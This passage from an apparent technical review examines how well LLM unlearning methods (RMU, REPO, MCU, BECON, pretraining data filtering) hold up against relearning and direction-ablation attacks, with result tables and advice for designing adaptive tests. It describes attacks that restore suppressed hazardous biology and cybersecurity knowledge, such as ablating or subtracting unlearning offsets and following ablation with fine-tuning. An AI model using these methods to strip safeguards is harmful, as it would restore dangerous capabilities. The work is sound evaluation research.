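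Later researchers have adopted and refined Deeb and Roger's test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) keeps the division into 80% for retraining and 20% for testing, but averages accuracy over ten epochs on WMDP before taking the maximum, so that one lucky epoch counts for less. Some newer methods do much better on such tests. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model retrained on two of five unlearned topics for 1,000 steps answered only 9 of 60 questions correctly on the other three. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 8% to 26%. The result could also occur if the model still stored the facts but they were suppressed separately.

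### How fast a model without the knowledge learns

The speed of relearning is also evidence of stored knowledge, but Deeb and Roger point out that it needs a baseline. Che, Casper and colleagues report in *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* that 50 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) sets up a small-scale comparison by training two models to imitate a third that lacks an ability, such as Korean. One starts from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Only the pretrained weights could have retained the ability, so faster relearning in that model would point to suppression.

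The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained provide a baseline for hazardous biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. In contrast, ten harmless examples restored 92% of the lost biology accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The models and training texts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a model that had lost the knowledge should not get it back from ten examples that don't contain it.

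## Unlearning methods meant to withstand ablation

Ablation undoes RMU because RMU trains the model to add nearly the same vector to its activations on every forget text, along a direction that the original model hardly uses. A more resistant method would have to avoid using a shared vector, place it along a direction whose removal would damage the model, or remove the knowledge from the weights.

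### Three ways to make ablation fail

Let $\delta_t$ be the change that unlearning makes to the activation of token $t$. The difference in means estimates the average of $\delta_t$ over the forget texts. If the changes point in different directions and average out to zero, the estimate gives an attacker no useful direction to ablate. An attacker who has both the original and unlearned models can still examine the individual changes and ablate the directions along which they vary most. To withstand this, the changes must also be spread over many directions. Suppose they are spread evenly over 400 orthogonal directions. Ablating 32 of them removes 8% of a typical change's squared length and leaves about 96% of its length. Ablating all 400 would remove nearly a tenth of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, which would probably harm the model.

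A shared vector can also resist ablation, though not subtraction, if it overlaps with information that later layers use. Suppose the original activations on two hazardous questions are $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, and later layers use the second axis to distinguish the questions. If unlearning adds 10 on that axis, the activations become $(1, 12, 0)$ and $(1, 9, 0)$. Ablating the axis turns both into $(1, 0, 0)$, so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Subtracting 10 on that axis instead restores both original activations exactly, and an attacker with the original model can measure the 10.

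duahaulaplanh measured this kind of overlap in Gemma-2-2B by ablating candidate directions from the original model and computing how much its predictions changed (the KL divergence). The change was 0.08 for the shared direction whose ablation restored most of the RMU model's accuracy, and 0.33 for a direction estimated from general harmful instructions. The original model evidently depended little on the direction RMU used. A defence based on overlap would have to raise that first figure.

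If the knowledge is gone, neither ablation nor subtraction can bring it back. A failed ablation looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other tests.

### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested their method against direction ablation itself. The method, REPO, targets toxic language instead of hazardous knowledge. Its training data consist of 24,576 prompts, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation. A small network, the discriminator, reads each token's activation after the last transformer block and predicts which kind of continuation the token belongs to. The language model trains to minimise

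$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's prediction error. The discriminator trains to lower this error while the language model trains to raise it. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless continuations close to the original ones. If training succeeded completely, the final activations on toxic text would match those on harmless text, and so would the predictions the model computes from them.

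Sepahvand and colleagues attacked the model with Łucki and colleagues' method, estimating one direction per layer from toxic text and ablating these directions while the unlearned model wrote. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to elicit toxic text. An automated tool, the Perspective API, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and the original Gemma-2B 0.486. The recovery share here is the toxicity regained divided by the toxicity lost:

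| | GPT-2 Medium, before | GPT-2 Medium, ablated | Recovery share | Gemma-2B, before | Gemma-2B, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 | 33% | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.335 | 37% | 0.439 | 0.442 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.315 | 31% | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.525 | 108% | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.335 | 2% | 0.412 | 0.415 |

On GPT-2 Medium, the REPO model was the least toxic both before and after ablation. Ablation restored about a third of the toxicity that REPO had removed, a similar share to NPO and DPO. The result doesn't support the claim that REPO resists ablation better than methods that train on outputs, although REPO clearly resists it better than RMU.

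The Gemma-2B result is weak evidence of resistance to ablation, even though ablation changed no model's score by more than 0.004. Those models included RMU, which the same attack undid completely on GPT-2 Medium, so the estimated directions were probably poor. Sepahvand and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model instead of changing all its weights, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

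Ablation may also be the wrong attack for a method like REPO. Suppose the original activation is $(1, 2, 5)$ on toxic text and $(1, 2, 0)$ on harmless text, and training changes the first to match the second. The difference in means between the original and trained models then points along the third axis, but ablating that axis leaves $(1, 2, 0)$ unchanged. An attacker would have to restore the 5. The affine correction can do this if it uses the original model's average on toxic text, so it would be a fairer test.

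Some evidence suggests that REPO changes more than one direction. On GPT-2 Small, a discriminator with two layers lowered toxicity to 0.191, while a linear one lowered it only to 0.240. A linear discriminator separates the two kinds of text along a single direction, so the discriminator's second layer apparently detected differences that one direction didn't capture. But the discriminator takes input only from the last block, and in the example that Sepahvand and colleagues plot, most of the change is in the later layers, so earlier layers may still represent toxicity much as before.

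### Moving the change into minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). The researchers applied principal component analysis to the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on forget texts. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and each of the many minor components accounted for little. According to the researchers, dominant components mostly represent what texts on a topic have in common, while minor ones represent details of individual texts.

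They then made the model unlearn cybersecurity with gradient ascent and fine-tuned it to bring the knowledge back. Unlearning had mainly changed the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less in the minor components. A simplified theory gives the reversed share along component $k$ as

$$1 - \exp(-b\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the original activations along that component, $T$ is the number of fine-tuning steps and $b$ is a constant. If $b\,\sigma_k^2\,T = 5$ for a dominant component, fine-tuning reverses 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only 5%.

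The formula reflects how closely the updates from related texts agree. Fine-tuning on different texts pushes the dominant components in similar ways, so the updates add up, while updates along the minor components differ and tend to cancel. The theory treats the effect of weight changes as linear, and the formula alone implies that an attack 100 times longer would reverse the minor components too. The researchers argue that the cancellation would prevent this even in a long attack.

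MCU therefore deletes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. Let $P$ be the projection that removes the direction of the average activation and the top $K-1$ principal components. The version based on RMU trains with

$$\lVert P h_t - c\,u \rVert^2.$$

The target $c\,u$ is still the same for every token. The gradient pushes each activation along $P(c\,u - h_t)$, so the shared term $c\,Pu$ should again produce a common offset. The original activations also vary relatively little in that subspace, so ablating the offset might do even less damage than in ordinary RMU, although low-variance directions can still matter. This version has no obvious protection against ablation.

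A second version modifies MLP Breaking, which trains each MLP output to be at right angles to the original model's output $h_t^0$ for the same token. With MCU, the loss for one token is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{P h_t \cdot P h_t^0}{\lVert P h_t^0 \rVert^2}\right).$$

This version pushes each activation away from its own original value, with no shared target. Because $P$ removes the average activation, the vectors $P h_t^0$ average to zero over the forget tokens, so the initial pushes largely cancel in a difference in means. This makes the method more likely to withstand the standard ablation, but an attacker could still search for several directions in the changes in individual activations.

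### What the tests of MCU show

The researchers used Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and measures accuracy on the others. They combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the gradients. Accuracy here means the average probability of the correct option, in per cent. The original model scored 64.0 on biology and 57.6 on cybersecurity:

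| | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
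| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone lowered accuracy after retraining by only 0.7 to 3.8 points. Adding it to CIR lowered accuracy by a further 3.3 to 8.1 points. The best combination kept MMLU at about 64.6%, compared with 65.1% in the original model. The choice of components seems to matter, because deleting 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6% after retraining.

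These differences were measured on only about 29 biology questions and 41 cybersecurity questions, the held-out fifth of sets of 144 and 203. The standard error of a single biology score could be as high as 9 points. The comparison between methods is more precise than this because all of them were tested on the same questions. MCU also helped in most tests on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Even so, the 3.3-point improvement on biology could easily be chance.

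The researchers also designed an adaptive attack that requires the original model. It fine-tunes the unlearned model until its MLP activations resemble the original model's on the retraining facts. The researchers then measured accuracy on the held-out facts. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent, the attack raised biology accuracy from 35.1% to 64.7%, about the original level. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 31.8% for MLP Breaking with CIR, and rose only from 23.9% to 28.0% for the version with MCU. On cybersecurity, the MCU version's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.7%.

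This attacker has strictly more access than one who only retrains, and the paper describes it as strictly stronger. But on cybersecurity, ordinary retraining recovered more from the MCU model than matching activations did.

The paper reports no test of direction ablation and leaves attacks that don't change the weights to future work. Activation matching gives some indirect evidence. If unlearning had added the same vector to the activations on all forget texts, training the model to cancel it on some facts should cancel it on the others too. The low scores are therefore evidence against a simple common offset in the MLP Breaking version. The paper gives no such result for RMU with MCU, the version most likely to have such an offset.

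### An adversarial penalty on single directions

The note on Gemma-2-2B by duahaulaplanh proposes to discourage RMU's common offset during training. The method alternates between two steps. The first searches for a direction $r$ of length one that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible when added to the activations:

$$\min_{\lVert r \rVert = 1}\; \text{average over } t \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(h_t + s\,r)\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}\bigr).$$

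Here $s$ is the size of the addition, $p$ is the resulting distribution over the next token, and the KL divergence is zero when all tokens are equally likely. Minimising it is the same as maximising the entropy of the output. The second step trains the model with an extra penalty on forget texts,

$$\lambda \times \text{average over } t \text{ of } (h_t \cdot r)^2,$$

which pushes the activations to have no component along $r$. The penalty supplements RMU's forget loss, because on its own it would tell the model only what to avoid. The hope is that training then finds a more complicated change than a single offset.

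The author names two weaknesses. The first is that high entropy may be the wrong target, since an attacker looks for the direction whose removal restores knowledge. The note's example of RMU output supports this concern, because the unlearned model repeats nearly identical sentences, and repetitive text is predictable. The second is that the offset may occupy several directions, in which case penalising one would not be enough.

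The two losses can also conflict. Suppose the search returns RMU's own vector $u$, and let $a$ be an activation's component along it. The combined loss along that direction is

$$(a - c)^2 + \lambda a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = c/(1+\lambda)$. With $c = 300$ and $\lambda = 1$, training would reduce the offset from 300 to 150, and ablation removes 150 as easily as 300. A much larger $\lambda$ might make the offset too weak to suppress answers, but then the model would need some other way to lower the forget loss. If the search instead returns a direction at right angles to $u$, the penalty doesn't touch the offset at all.

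The proposal has not yet been tested. In the note, which has not been peer reviewed, duahaulaplanh plans to run experiments once enough computing power is available. The benchmark results later on the page all come from ablating ordinary RMU.

### Why resistance to relearning is not enough

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a method meant to make a model hard to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour. BECON adds two kinds of terms to the training loss. One penalises how much a small step of harmful fine-tuning would lower the harmful loss, so that the released weights lie on a plateau where gradients are small. The other increases the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss, which tends to slow gradient descent.

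One experiment used NPO, with and without BECON, to make Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology. Both models started at about 26% accuracy. After three epochs of relearning on forget texts, the NPO model had risen to 51%, while the NPO + BECON model stayed at 26%. With 60 relearning examples, the NPO model scored 63% and the NPO + BECON model scored 36%.

The protection weakens as the attacker trains for longer. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, a moderation model flagged 1% of an immunized Llama-2 7B's answers as harmful after 5 epochs of harmful fine-tuning, 27% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

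Ablation takes no gradient steps, so a plateau doesn't hinder it. A large offset can even help to create one. Each layer rescales its input $x$ to a standard length, and the derivative of $x/\lVert x \rVert$ is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right).$$

Making $x$ longer shrinks the gradient that passes back through the rescaling, and the second factor removes the part of the gradient along $x$. So when the offset dominates $x$, fine-tuning gets little signal to shorten it, but ablation deletes it in one operation. It is unknown whether BECON produces such an offset, and its resistance to relearning doesn't rule one out. Łucki and colleagues recovered 45% of the lost biology accuracy by ablating an NPO version of the same model, so an obvious next test is to run the same attack on NPO with BECON.

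The results from Sepahvand and colleagues show that a model can resist fine-tuning but not ablation, or the reverse. Fine-tuning their RMU version of GPT-2 Medium on harmless examples left its toxicity practically unchanged at 0.362, but ablation raised it to 0.525. Ablation hardly affected the circuit-breaking version, while fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised its toxicity from 0.332 to 0.678, well above the original model's.

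### Models that never learned the material

Filtering dangerous texts out of the pretraining data leaves no hidden knowledge in the model, provided the filter catches them. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained this way have no earlier version with the knowledge, so there is no unlearning offset to ablate. Fine-tuning them on harmless Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset did not change their scores on the biological-threat questions. The same fine-tuning weakened safeguards based on circuit breaking, including a version that also used latent adversarial training, which trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its activations.

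Across all the attacks, the filtered models were the most resistant in every case but one. However, attacks that alter a model's internal activations were "surprisingly effective" on multiple-choice questions, though not on cloze questions. Filtering should have left little hazardous knowledge to recover, so the altered activations probably helped the models exploit shortcuts in the answer options. A similar gain in an unlearned model could therefore be mistaken for evidence of suppressed knowledge.

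Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair a model that already exists. It can be combined with other safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering with circuit breaking protected models better than filtering alone.

### What an adaptive test should include

An adaptive test fits the attack to the defence. The tester should estimate a separate direction for ablation at every layer, since doing so in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B raised recovery of the lost biology accuracy from 70% to 100%. If the difference in means is small or ablating it fails, the tester should then analyse the differences between the two models on individual texts and ablate progressively more directions. Reporting biology and MMLU accuracy at each step would show whether recovery stops because no suppression remains or because the model is breaking down. With MCU, a principal component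 analysis of the original activations would rank the relevant directions near the bottom, so the analysis should use the changes in activations instead.

The tester should also vary the operation. Setting a component to zero works against a method that adds a vector. If the method removes a component, the tester should restore the component's original average, and if an offset overlaps with useful information, the tester should subtract the offset. An attacker with the original model can try all three.

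Interpreting a failure requires controls. Running the same attack on ordinary RMU would have exposed the problem with Gemma-2B early, because an attack that can't undo RMU is a poor test of other unlearning methods. Ablating the same directions from the original model measures the damage from ablation alone. Unlearning and then ablating a model trained on filtered data shows how much the score can rise in a model that lacks the knowledge.

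The questions used for the final score should not be used to choose directions, and there should be enough of them to measure accuracy precisely. At an accuracy of 30%, a margin of error of ±5 points requires about 340 independent questions, more than ten times as many as in the held-out biology set for MCU. Cloze questions and written answers would help separate knowledge from test-taking skill.

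Attackers can also ablate a direction in the weights and then fine-tune the edited model on a few harmless examples. If ablation removes the shared part of the suppression and fine-tuning reverses some of the rest, the combination could recover more of the unlearned knowledge than either attack alone. The published tests of REPO and MCU apply their attacks one at a time.
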